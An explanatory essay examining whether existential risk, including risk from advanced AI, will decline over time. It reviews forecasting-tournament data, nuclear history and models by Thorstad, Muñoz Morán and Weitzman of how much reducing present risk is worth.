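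The experts may not have been typical of their fields. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute surveyed the public, asking people for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested how much smaller.

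The people who best predicted others' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower forecasts of risk themselves. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24% instead of 3%. Hadshar warns that good reciprocal scores may not mean good long-range forecasts. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they form a small community and have often discussed forecasts together.

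Even so, the hazard in the top AI experts' forecasts also peaked between 2031 and 2050, then fell by about a fifth. This is weak evidence because there were only five of them, but it shows that people can disagree more than tenfold about the size of the risk and still roughly agree on its timing.

### What happens after 2100?

Most of the tournament's questions stopped at 2100, which is too soon to test whether a time of perils will end. A survey after the tournament went a century further. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. Their median answers lead to different patterns:

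| If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2200 | Risk from 2100 to 2200, if humanity reaches 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 experts | 6% | 7% | 1.1% |
| 78 superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 2.0% |

The experts' answers look like a transition risk, with most of the danger before 2100 and much less in the following century. The superforecasters' answers look more like a state risk that persists or grows. How much the experts' estimates fall depends on the question. When asked about AI that raises world output by 15% in a year, they put the risk at 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200, which leaves about 2.1% for the 22nd century.

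The difference between the groups is important because forecasters have rarely been asked about the drop in risk that the time of perils hypothesis requires. The group that thought AI more dangerous was also the one that expected the danger to pass. But a few dozen rounded answers are very little evidence for a claim about risk over centuries.

Forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If powerful AI now seems likely to arrive earlier than they expected, the danger from its arrival should come earlier too. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. He did not rule out its arrival within nine months.

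If the whole risk from AI came at the moment of arrival, Ord's date would imply about a 50% chance of arrival before 2038, and perhaps about half of the AI risk would fall before then too. The risk would then come much earlier in the century than the tournament's medians suggest. This inference is rough because an early arrival could be more dangerous than a late one, and the systems could remain dangerous afterwards. The AI Futures Project's 75% applies to one scenario of development at full speed, so it is not a competing forecast.

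Forecasts to 2100 also barely constrain the risk after 2100. Suppose the superforecasters are right about this century. The total risk over a thousand years would then be about 13% if the hazard stayed at its 2051 to 2100 average after 2100, but about 2% if it halved every 50 years from then on.

Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) models the risk of an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years in three ways. The first model includes a time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves at random between stages that carry different dangers. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. He uses Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result to cap the natural hazard, and fits the models to the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100.

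The median risk ranges from about 1%, in a "post-alignment" case, to about 49%, in a version of the third model. The gap between models is larger than the uncertainty within any one of them. He concludes that a figure for long-term existential risk depends mainly on the shape its author assumed for the hazard. The forecasts also contain almost no information about how the risk of extinction relates to the risk of collapse, so his answer on that point comes from his starting assumptions.

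### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Older technologies also provide evidence about whether protection tends to catch up with the risk. Nuclear weapons are the most relevant case, because people have lived with them for 81 years and had to learn to manage them without first fighting a nuclear war.

Some evidence suggests that the danger of nuclear war has fallen since 1962. If Kennedy's odds were right, the cumulative hazard of nuclear war that year was at least 0.4. If the average hazard since then had been above 3.6% a year, the chance of going 64 years without a nuclear war would have been less than 10%. By that standard, 1962 was more than ten times as dangerous as the average year since. But this calculation depends on Kennedy's impression of a crisis he was in, and another crisis could raise the hazard again.

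Near-misses led to better protection. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev found it so slow and difficult to communicate during the Cuban Missile Crisis that they set up a direct line afterwards, according to 80,000 Hours' *#72*, an interview with Ord. The two countries later found ways to disarm without trusting each other. Ord says they cut bombers in half on the runway and pulled the pieces apart so that the other side's spy planes could see. He thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time.

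A safeguard added after one crisis may not prevent the next kind of failure. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but it could not stop a Soviet warning system from mistaking sunlight on clouds for American missiles in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

The tournament's superforecasters expected only modest further progress. Their forecasts imply that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe is about 0.06% a year until 2030, 0.07% from then until 2050, and 0.045% afterwards. The annual risk thus falls by about a third after 2050, more than a century after the first nuclear bomb.

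Their forecasts of extinction from nuclear war instead rise, from about 1 in a million per year before 2030 to about 13 in a million after 2050. They may have expected nuclear wars to become rarer but deadlier, but it is more likely that people are bad at forecasting such small probabilities. *Extinction of the human species* explains why the numbers are so small: a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

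Nuclear arsenals may also add more existential risk through their role in great-power war than by causing extinction directly. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at 0.1% over the century. In the earlier interview, he estimates that great-power war effectively adds more than one percentage point, presumably because countries at war would manage other dangers badly. If so, a country could make its missiles safer and still leave most of the danger from great-power rivalry in place.

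### Learning when the first failure is the last

Airlines became much safer partly because investigators examined each crash, found out what had gone wrong, and recommended changes for every similar aircraft. There were enough crashes to reveal most of the common faults, but no crash could end aviation.

An invented example shows why this kind of learning does not work for existential risk. Suppose a technology has ten hidden faults, each of which causes an accident at a rate of 1% a year, and engineers find and repair a fault only after it has caused an accident. The accident rate starts at 10% a year and falls to 3.7% after a century, by which time engineers have repaired about six of the ten faults on average.

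Now suppose that any of these accidents would destroy humanity. People still alive after a century have had no accidents, so they have found no faults. They face the same 10% hazard as at the start, and their chance of surviving that long was about one in 22,000. Learning from failures therefore cannot lower an existential hazard, because survivors have had no failures to learn from.

Engineers can learn from near-misses instead of failures if near-misses are common enough. Suppose each of the ten faults causes either a near-miss, after which engineers repair the fault, or a catastrophe. If near-misses are 10 times as common as catastrophes, humanity has about a 39% chance of surviving until all ten faults are repaired. If they are 100 times as common, the chance is about 91%. The hazard falls over time in both cases, but in the first case humanity probably does not survive long enough to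 benefit.

The example assumes that people repair a fault correctly the first time, which they don't always do. 80,000 Hours describes a UK laboratory where a virus escaped through a badly maintained pipe and caused an outbreak. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and another leak occurred two weeks later.

The example also assumes that no new faults appear, which is often false even for technologies with a long history. Nuclear power has had few severe accidents, and they had different causes. Operators misread a stuck valve at Three Mile Island in 1979, and a badly run test destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986. What engineers learned from those accidents did not prevent the one at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems.

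Whether the risk from a future technology declines depends largely on whether small failures come first and resemble the large ones. Engineers can learn from a laboratory leak which pipes and filters are weak, but they learn little from it about how to stop someone from releasing a pathogen on purpose. Some teams in the tournament argued that people may get only a few attempts to build advanced AI safely, particularly if its capabilities grow quickly. Others replied that AI systems may help with safety research and that more people are working on the problem.

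Ord is more hopeful about a slow transition. He told Wiblin that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible, which could persuade the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. A sudden jump in capability would remove that warning, so people would need to have protection ready beforehand.

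## How valuable is it to reduce risk now if the risk will later fall?

Preventing extinction this century preserves a long future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. The value of reducing risk today therefore depends on how dangerous those centuries will be. If the risk is high and stays high forever, reducing it now does much less good than one might expect.

### If the risk never changes

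In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let v be the value of one century of human existence at its present level, and r the existential risk per century. The model assumes that neither ever changes, and that nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so the expected value of the future is

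v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they were. If f is 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18%. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth v, and the future beyond it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

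f·r × v/r = f·v

The risk cancels out, so halving a high risk is worth exactly as much as halving a low one:

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this century if the risk halves | Value if humanity survives this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 1 point | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 500v | 0.5v |

When the risk is high, humanity probably has a short future to save. When it is low, the future is long, but halving the risk barely changes humanity's chance of getting it. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v.

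That is still a lot by ordinary standards. Eight billion people living for a century add up to 800 billion years of life, so a 10% reduction is worth 80 billion years. Thorstad is arguing against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else people could do. In this model, lowering this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth less than one year of one person's life. He points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

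### Why permanent danger weakens the case

In this model, a pessimist and an optimist should value the same relative reduction in risk equally. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, the pessimist should value it less, because each point is worth v/(100r). Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk starts at 20%, but 0.5v if it starts at 0.2%.

Longer-lasting reductions do not help the pessimist much either. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth N·v, because humanity gains N safe centuries and then faces the same future as before. If people could reduce the risk by a fraction f in every century forever, the gain would be

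[f/(1 − f)]·(v/r)

At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% reduction is worth about 0.56v, and a permanent 90% reduction is worth 45v. At a risk of 0.2%, a permanent 10% reduction is worth about 56v.

These comparisons ignore how hard it is to reduce the risk. If governments have neglected a 20% risk, there may be easy ways to remove a tenth of it, while removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk could be very difficult. In a footnote to his later paper on the mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad accepts that lower background risk might make further reductions harder. A high risk can therefore be a good reason to act, even though a reduction of a given size is worth no more than it would be if the risk were low.

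### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may contain more people with better lives. *High risk, low reward* considers what happens if the value of the nth century is n, n² or n³ times v. The last of these, cubic growth, could occur if people settled planets in every direction at a steady speed, because the volume of space they occupied would grow with the cube of time. A 10% reduction in this century's risk would then be worth the following:

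| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth adds most to the value of reducing risk when the risk is low, because most of the extra value lies in distant centuries that humanity would probably never reach if the risk were high. With quadratic growth, the reduction is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%.

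Exponential growth in the value of each century would overturn the result. If the risk is 20% per century, the value of the future is infinite when each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, which is growth of only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that no fixed rate of growth can last forever. At 2.1% a year, yearly output per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

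The value of a century could also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Even without a catastrophe, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. If that is right, no decline in risk could make the future astronomically valuable. But the projection assumes that people will keep having small families for many centuries, and nobody can know whether they will.

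### If the danger ends

A time of perils changes the calculation much more than a modest amount of growth does. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower post-peril risk. Let V_safe be the value of the future once the danger has passed. The constant-risk formula puts it at 99v if the post-peril risk is 1% per century, 999v if it is 0.1%, and 9,999v if it is 0.01%. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

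f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1)·f·V_safe

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the perilous centuries, which cannot exceed f·v. Any very large value must come from r(1 − r)^(N−1)·f·V_safe, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor". This term is the product of the chance that the reduction prevents a catastrophe this century (f·r), the chance that humanity survives the rest of the perilous period ((1 − r)^(N−1)), and the value of the safe future (V_safe).

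For example, suppose the risk is 20% this century, 20% next century, and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Humanity would then have an 80% chance of surviving the second century and reaching a future worth 999v. The reduction is therefore worth about 16v (2% × 80% × 999v), or 160 times what it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20%.

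*High risk, low reward* gives these values for a 10% reduction:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(The text of the draft attaches the 160v to a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but its own table and formula both give 16v.)

Reducing risk now is extremely valuable only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Each extra perilous century cuts humanity's chance of reaching the safer period by a fifth, so ten more would roughly cancel the benefit of making that period ten times as safe. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the later risk hardly matters, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

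Thorstad compares this with a person's chances of survival. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had left.

The lowest post-peril risk in the table, 0.01% per century, would be hard to reach. It is close to the tightest upper limit on natural extinction risk, so almost every man-made danger might have to disappear. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or space settlement will reduce the risk enough, and he does not assess whether advanced AI could.

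If the perilous period is short, however, pessimists about the present have a stronger reason than optimists to reduce risk. The crucial factor is largest when r equals 1/N, so for a period of two centuries it keeps growing until the risk reaches 50% per century. Suppose the post-peril risk is 0.01%. If the danger lasts two centuries, a 10% reduction is worth 160v when the risk during the perilous period is 20%, but only about 20v when it is 2%. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the reduction is worth more at the lower risk, about 7.5v at 2% compared with 0.1v at 20%.

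### Several dangerous periods

A time of perils might be followed by another. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán calls these periods "great filters", which a civilisation must get through if it is to last. He suggests that if advanced AI is the first, later ones could include escaping the dying Sun or meeting hostile aliens.

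His model works in years instead of centuries, so it can handle brief reductions in risk. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century (20% in total), then 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 29 years of the world at its present level, because it raises the chance of surviving those five years by about 0.56 percentage points, and humanity can expect roughly 5,100 years if it survives.

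Muñoz Morán then compares 20 combinations of risk and growth. The table below shows what it is worth to reduce the risk by 0.01% of its level if the value of a year never changes. The unit is a day or an hour of the world as it is now:

| Pattern of risk | Reduction lasts 5 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 11 days | 16 days |
| Gradual decay | 4.6 hours | 12 days | 18 days |
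| One time of perils | 3.2 days | 76 days | 114 days |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 62 days | 139 days |

Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing risk now by about 18% if the reduction lasts 500 years or less. (Muñoz Morán gives about 25% in his summary, but his table shows 18% or 19%.) If the reduction lasts 2,000 years, a second period raises the value instead, presumably because the reduction then helps humanity through both. So one more dangerous period would not weaken the case for acting now very much, but a long series of them would, as a single very long one does.

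In these results, reducing risk today is barely more valuable when risk decays gradually than when it stays constant, because the risk falls very slowly under the chosen settings. Reducing risk today becomes much more valuable only if the risk later falls fast enough that people who survive the present danger can expect a much longer future.

Making a risk reduction last longer brings diminishing returns. In the time of perils, a reduction that lasts 500 years is worth about 23 times as much as one that lasts five, although it lasts 100 times as long. Muñoz Morán suspects that reductions rarely last more than 50 years. Political or technological change can undo them, and someone else might have made the same reduction a few years later.

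Growth in value affects the worth of reducing risk now far more than a second dangerous period does. In the time of perils, a five-year reduction in risk is worth about 6 million times as much if value grows cubically as if it stays constant.

### Why a permanent minimum risk keeps the values finite

None of the 20 combinations gives an infinite value, even in a universe that never ends. Muñoz Morán proves that this follows from assuming that the risk settles at some level above zero. Each year's contribution to the value of the future is the chance that humanity is still alive multiplied by what that year is worth. From one year to the next, this contribution changes by a factor of

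(1 − r)·(next year's value ÷ this year's value)

where r is now the risk per year. If the risk never falls below 0.01% a year, 1 − r is at most 0.9999. With constant value, every contribution is therefore smaller than the one before by at least that proportion, and the total is finite. Cubic growth makes the contributions rise at first, but the growth rate slows as time passes. By year 100,000 the value is rising by only about 0.003% a year, which is less than the risk takes away, so the contributions shrink and the total is again finite.

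The proof fails if the risk falls towards zero, or if value grows exponentially without limit. We can therefore learn little from it about the actual future unless we have good reason to expect a permanent minimum risk.

The value of reducing risk now also depends on how low the risk later falls. A risk of 0.01% a year is about 1% per century, almost 90 times the tightest upper limit on natural risk. At that level, a civilisation that had survived its time of perils would last another 10,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a million years would be about 4 in 10^44. People who believe in a time of perils usually expect a much safer future.

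Suppose instead that the risk is 20% this century and halves every century, and that the Earth stays habitable for ten million centuries. If humanity survives this century, it has about an 81% chance of surviving all the rest. A 10% reduction in this century's risk would then be worth about 160,000v even without any growth in value, which is a thousand times the largest figure in Thorstad's table. If there were no limit on how long humanity could survive, the reduction's value would be infinite.

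### Reductions in total risk and in this century's risk

A tiny reduction in existential risk can be very hard or fairly easy to achieve, depending on the period it covers. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the future would contain 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth 100 million lives.

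Thorstad objects that this calculation uses cumulative risk, meaning the probability that a catastrophe happens at any time in those billion years. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)^N

For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk per century has to average less than about two in a million. If the risk would otherwise be 20% in every century, lowering the cumulative risk by 10^−8, or one-millionth of a percentage point, therefore requires making the average century about 100,000 times safer. People alive today can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

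If people lower only this century's risk by 10^−8, the number of lives they save depends on what happens to the risk afterwards. With Bostrom's population, the results are as follows:

| Risk in later centuries | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% each | 50 |
| 1% each | 1,000 |
| 0.01% each | 100,000 |
| 10% in the next century, then halving every century | 81 million |
| None | 100 million |

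Bostrom's figure is therefore nearly right if the risk soon falls towards zero, but two million times too high if it stays at 20%. Anyone who values a reduction in this century's risk by multiplying it by the number of lives the future could hold is assuming that the risk will fall towards zero.

Thorstad also stresses that many generations would have to cooperate to keep the cumulative risk low. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. But the average is a poor guide to the chance of survival, which is still 90% if a single 10% risk is followed by complete safety. The harder problem is that any later generation could take a similar risk, and people today can do little to stop it.

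The same issue affects estimates of what safety costs. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They assumed ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no such catastrophe occurred. In their most favourable case, where biological risk is 2% per century, the programme would save a year of life for every 12.5 cents spent.

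Thorstad recalculates this assuming a total existential risk of 20% in every century. The cost rises to about $50 per year of life, even if the programme reduces biological risk forever. If it reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $250, above his benchmark of roughly $100 for the best global health charities. But if the total risk were 20% this century and 0.01% per century after that, the same one-century reduction would cost about 20 cents per year of life.

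## What follows if nobody knows whether the risk will fall?

The values worked out so far assume that people know the pattern of risk, for example 20% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards. Nobody knows the actual pattern, so the obvious response is to average over the possible ones. The results are easy to misread, partly because the estimated risk falls over time even if the world never becomes any safer.

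### How survival lowers the estimate

Suppose that there are two equally likely worlds. In one the risk is 20% per century forever, and in the other it is 0.1% per century forever. The best estimate of this century's risk is about 10%, halfway between the two. If humanity gets through the century, people learn something, because survival was more likely in the safe world (99.9%) than in the dangerous one (80%). After ten centuries, the probability that they live in the dangerous world has fallen to

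0.8^10 / (0.8^10 + 0.999^10) = 9.8%

and the estimated risk for the next century is about 2%.

| Centuries survived | Probability of being in the dangerous world | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 0.0015% | 0.10% |

The decline is a selection effect. Nobody in either kind of world has built a sensor or signed a treaty, but humanity has not survived in most of the dangerous worlds. People today can predict the decline, so their estimate of the risk in the eleventh century, if humanity reaches it, should already be 2%.

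Uncertainty about whether the risk will fall makes a large difference to long-run forecasts. Assuming a 10% risk in every century gives humanity a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries and about one chance in 40,000 of surviving a hundred. Averaging the chances of survival in the two worlds instead gives 55% for ten centuries and 45% for a hundred.

The effect occurs only if the difference between the worlds lasts from century to century. If a new coin toss set each century's risk at either 20% or 0.1%, people would learn nothing about the next century's risk by surviving this one, and their estimate would stay at about 10%.

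### Uncertain discount rates and uncertain hazards

Economists encountered the same mathematics when valuing benefits in the distant future. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered projects whose effects last for centuries, such as slowing climate change, when nobody knows what interest rate will apply. He showed that one should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today) rather than the interest rates.

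Suppose the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. A dollar paid in 200 years is worth 13.5 cents today at the lower rate and almost nothing at the higher one, so it is worth 6.8 cents on average. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only a quarter of a cent. The further ahead the payment, the less the high rate matters, until only the lowest possible rate counts.

The rate to use at time t is a weighted average of the possible rates r_j:

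R(t) = Σ w_j·r_j, where w_j = p_j·a_j / Σ p_i·a_i

Here p_j is the probability of scenario j, and a_j is its discount factor at time t. If the rates are hazard rates, the discount factors are survival probabilities, and the weights are the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives in the example of the two worlds. Weitzman also derives how fast R falls when the rates are constant:

dR/dt = −Σ w_j·(r_j − R)²

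The right-hand side is minus the variance of the possible rates. The decline therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about which rate is correct, and it stops once all the weight is on one rate. He notes that the result fails in the very long run if rates tend to drift back to a common average, for much the same reason as in the coin-toss case.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, began with experiments on how people value delayed rewards. If there is a known, constant hazard of losing a reward, its value should fall exponentially with the delay. But people in experiments chose as if the hazard were lower for longer delays. An unknown hazard can explain this. As *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) sets out the result, if the hazard is constant but unknown, and its probability distribution is exponential with mean k, the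 expected chance of survival is

S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The estimated hazard is then k/(1 + kt). If k is 0.223 per century, which corresponds to a 20% risk, the estimate falls to 0.069 after ten centuries and to about 0.01 after a hundred. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a more general formula for gamma distributions, which include the exponential.

In the long run this estimate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever. Learning cannot create such a chance, because humanity's overall chance of surviving forever is an average over the worlds it might be in, and its chance in each world with a constant hazard above zero is zero.

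### Why a falling estimate does not make action more valuable

A falling estimate does not have the same consequences as a time of perils, even though the two look alike on a graph. In both of the original worlds, the level of the constant risk cancels out, so a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in each world and therefore 0.1v on average.

It is easy to overestimate the value of the reduction by multiplying averages taken across the two worlds. The average risk is 10%, so the reduction seems to raise the chance of surviving the century by one percentage point. If humanity survives the century, the future is worth 5v in the dangerous world and 1,000v in the safe one, or about 500v on average. Multiplying one percent by 500v gives 5v, which is 50 times too high because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. If the reduction prevents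 a catastrophe, there is a 99.5% chance that it does so in the dangerous world, where humanity will probably last only a few more centuries.

The EA Forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* makes a related objection. It points out that the expected value of the future comes almost entirely from a few astronomically good outcomes, while the only obvious effect of reducing near-term risk is to make the worst outcomes less likely. That probability might move to only slightly better outcomes, such as the last person dying in 2050 instead of 2049.

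The post supports this mainly with analogies, such as a pen missing from a desk, which is probably still nearby. That is weak evidence about extinction, since people who avoid one catastrophe are not usually on the brink of another. But the objection is largely right about the two worlds where risk stays constant, because the danger that gives people something to prevent also makes the future short. It is much weaker in a time of perils, where the same world has high risk now and low risk later.

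Uncertainty does add value if an action removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed fraction. The simulated Kuznets curve used Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year, but the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested this was at least ten times too high. Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that anyone who finds the two rates equally credible should use a rate much closer to Ng's. Humanity would last about 1,000 more years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it, so preventing a single 0.1% chance of extinction today would save one year or ten, or 5.5 on average. Averaging the two rates first would give only 1.8 years, so accounting for the uncertainty this way roughly triples the value, which matters but is far from an astronomical increase.

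### A 10% chance of a short time of perils

The average changes much more if one of the possibilities is that the risk really will fall. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v if the danger lasts two centuries at 20% and then drops to 0.01%, as calculated earlier, and 0.1v if the danger never ends. Someone who gives the short time of perils a 10% probability and permanent danger a 90% probability should value the reduction at

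0.1 × 160v + 0.9 × 0.1v ≈ 16v

More than 99% of this comes from the possibility of a time of perils, which they think is unlikely. The two possibilities would contribute equally if the probability of a time of perils were about one in 1,600.

Supporters of work on existential risk can therefore accept that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Shulman cited Weitzman's paper when he made this argument against Thorstad, in the comment where he listed the seven protective developments. He thought humanity had a more than 50% chance of reaching a robustly safe state, and said that Thorstad's conclusion would require well over 99% confidence that it will not.

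*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes a similar point from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. The warning is sensible, but it is not separate evidence that the risk will fall. For humanity to have even a 10% chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about one in four million per century. Anyone who agrees with Beckstead but is pessimistic about this century therefore already thinks there is a sizeable chance that the risk will fall enormously.

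### Thorstad's replies on small probabilities

In the online discussion of his 2022 paper, Thorstad granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a short time of perils followed by very low risk would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable. Whether it does depends on how large the prize is. The table shows the average value of the same 10% reduction for three possible prizes, if the reduction is worth 0.1v otherwise:

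| Credence in a time of perils | Prize of 160v | Prize of 160,000v | Prize of 160 million v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16v | 16,000v | 16 million v |
| 1% | 1.7v | 1,600v | 1.6 million v |
| 0.1% | 0.26v | 160v | 160,000v |
| One in a million | 0.1v | 0.26v | 160v |

The middle prize is roughly the value of the reduction if the risk halves every century and the Earth stays habitable for a billion years. The largest applies if humanity could last a trillion years. At a credence of 10%, the reduction is very valuable whichever prize is right, but at a credence of one in a million, it is worth almost nothing extra unless the future is immensely long.

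Thorstad's first reply was that uncertainty about the time of perils is only one of several reasons to lower the estimate. Suppose the best way to help the far future is estimated to be 10^15 times better than the best way to help people now. A credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils would reduce that factor to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory behind the estimate would reduce it further, and so would the possibility that the future will be bad. He did not claim that any single doubt was decisive. His reply is strong if the credence is one in 100,000, but a credence of 10% would only reduce the factor to 10^14.

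He also said that the form of the hypothesis matters. The risk might fall for a while and then rise again whenever a new technology or a reckless leader appeared. Suppose that after two perilous centuries the risk is 0.01% in most centuries but returns to 20% in one century out of fifty, at random. The average risk is then about 0.4% per century, and the 160v falls to about 4v. A 10% credence in this version would raise the average value of the reduction only from 0.1v to about 0.5v.

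Thorstad's last two replies were about where the credence that risk will fall comes from. Few quantities in nature rise, soon drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever. Without any argument that existential risk will do this, he would give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion. Anyone who gives it a higher probability needs reasons to expect the fall.

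Another participant answered that the alternatives are surprising too. Existential risk was very low for most of history, so if it is high now, it has already jumped once, and it is not obvious that it will stay high. Others pointed out that if large jumps are rare, we should expect the present level to last, and that only some possible declines are fast and deep enough to matter. The first participant then accepted that one might start with a credence of between 0.1% and 10% in the hypothesis.

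That seems a more reasonable starting point than one in a million for the broad claim that the risk will fall a long way and stay low. Thorstad's figure is easier to defend for a narrow version, in which the fall comes within 200 years and the risk never rises again.

### Tiny chances of vast value

In the table, a one-in-a-million chance of the largest prize counts for as much as a guarantee of the smallest. Many philosophers call it fanaticism to let such remote chances decide what to do. In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* cites Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith on the worry that expected-value reasoning gives too much weight to small probabilities of astronomical gain.

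One remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, but it is hard to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. With a 10% credence in a time of perils, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% has about one chance in 500 of preventing a catastrophe in a world where the danger soon ends. If a million people contributed equally to the work, each would account for one chance in 500 million. If the threshold were higher than that, applying it to each person would stop all of them from contributing, even though their combined chance of preventing a catastrophe is high by the standards of public safety.

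Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, rejects the remedy for a different reason. He argues that a small probability alone doesn't justify ignoring a disaster, because its importance depends on the probability multiplied by the harm. People can safely ignore an unlikely outcome if they know the harm is limited, as when only a small part of their wealth is at stake, but the harm has no such limit when everything is at stake.

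These arguments show that the dispute over fanaticism matters far more for a credence of one in a million than for one of 10%. Someone who refuses to gamble on a one-in-a-million hypothesis can still take a hypothesis with a 10% chance seriously. The arguments do not show that people must act on every remote chance.

### Infinite expected values

Averaging across the possible worlds fails if reducing risk has infinite value in one of them, as it does when the risk halves every century and the future has no end. Reducing risk then has infinite expected value for anyone who gives that world any credence, whether 10% or one in a trillion, and a large reduction has no more expected value than a small one.

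Humanity's future can have an infinite expected length even if it is finite in every possible world. Under Sozou's formula, for example, humanity is certain to die out eventually at every hazard rate above zero, but the expected length of its future, ∫ dt/(1 + kt), is infinite because very low hazard rates are just likely enough. The infinity mostly doesn't matter here, because a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk is still worth only 0.1v.

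*High risk, low reward* offers three responses to infinite values. Humanity may be unable to create infinite value, because it can only reach a finite region of space. Small chances of infinite value make the problem of fanaticism worse. And infinite decision theory is so unsettled that it may be wise not to draw moral conclusions that depend on it.

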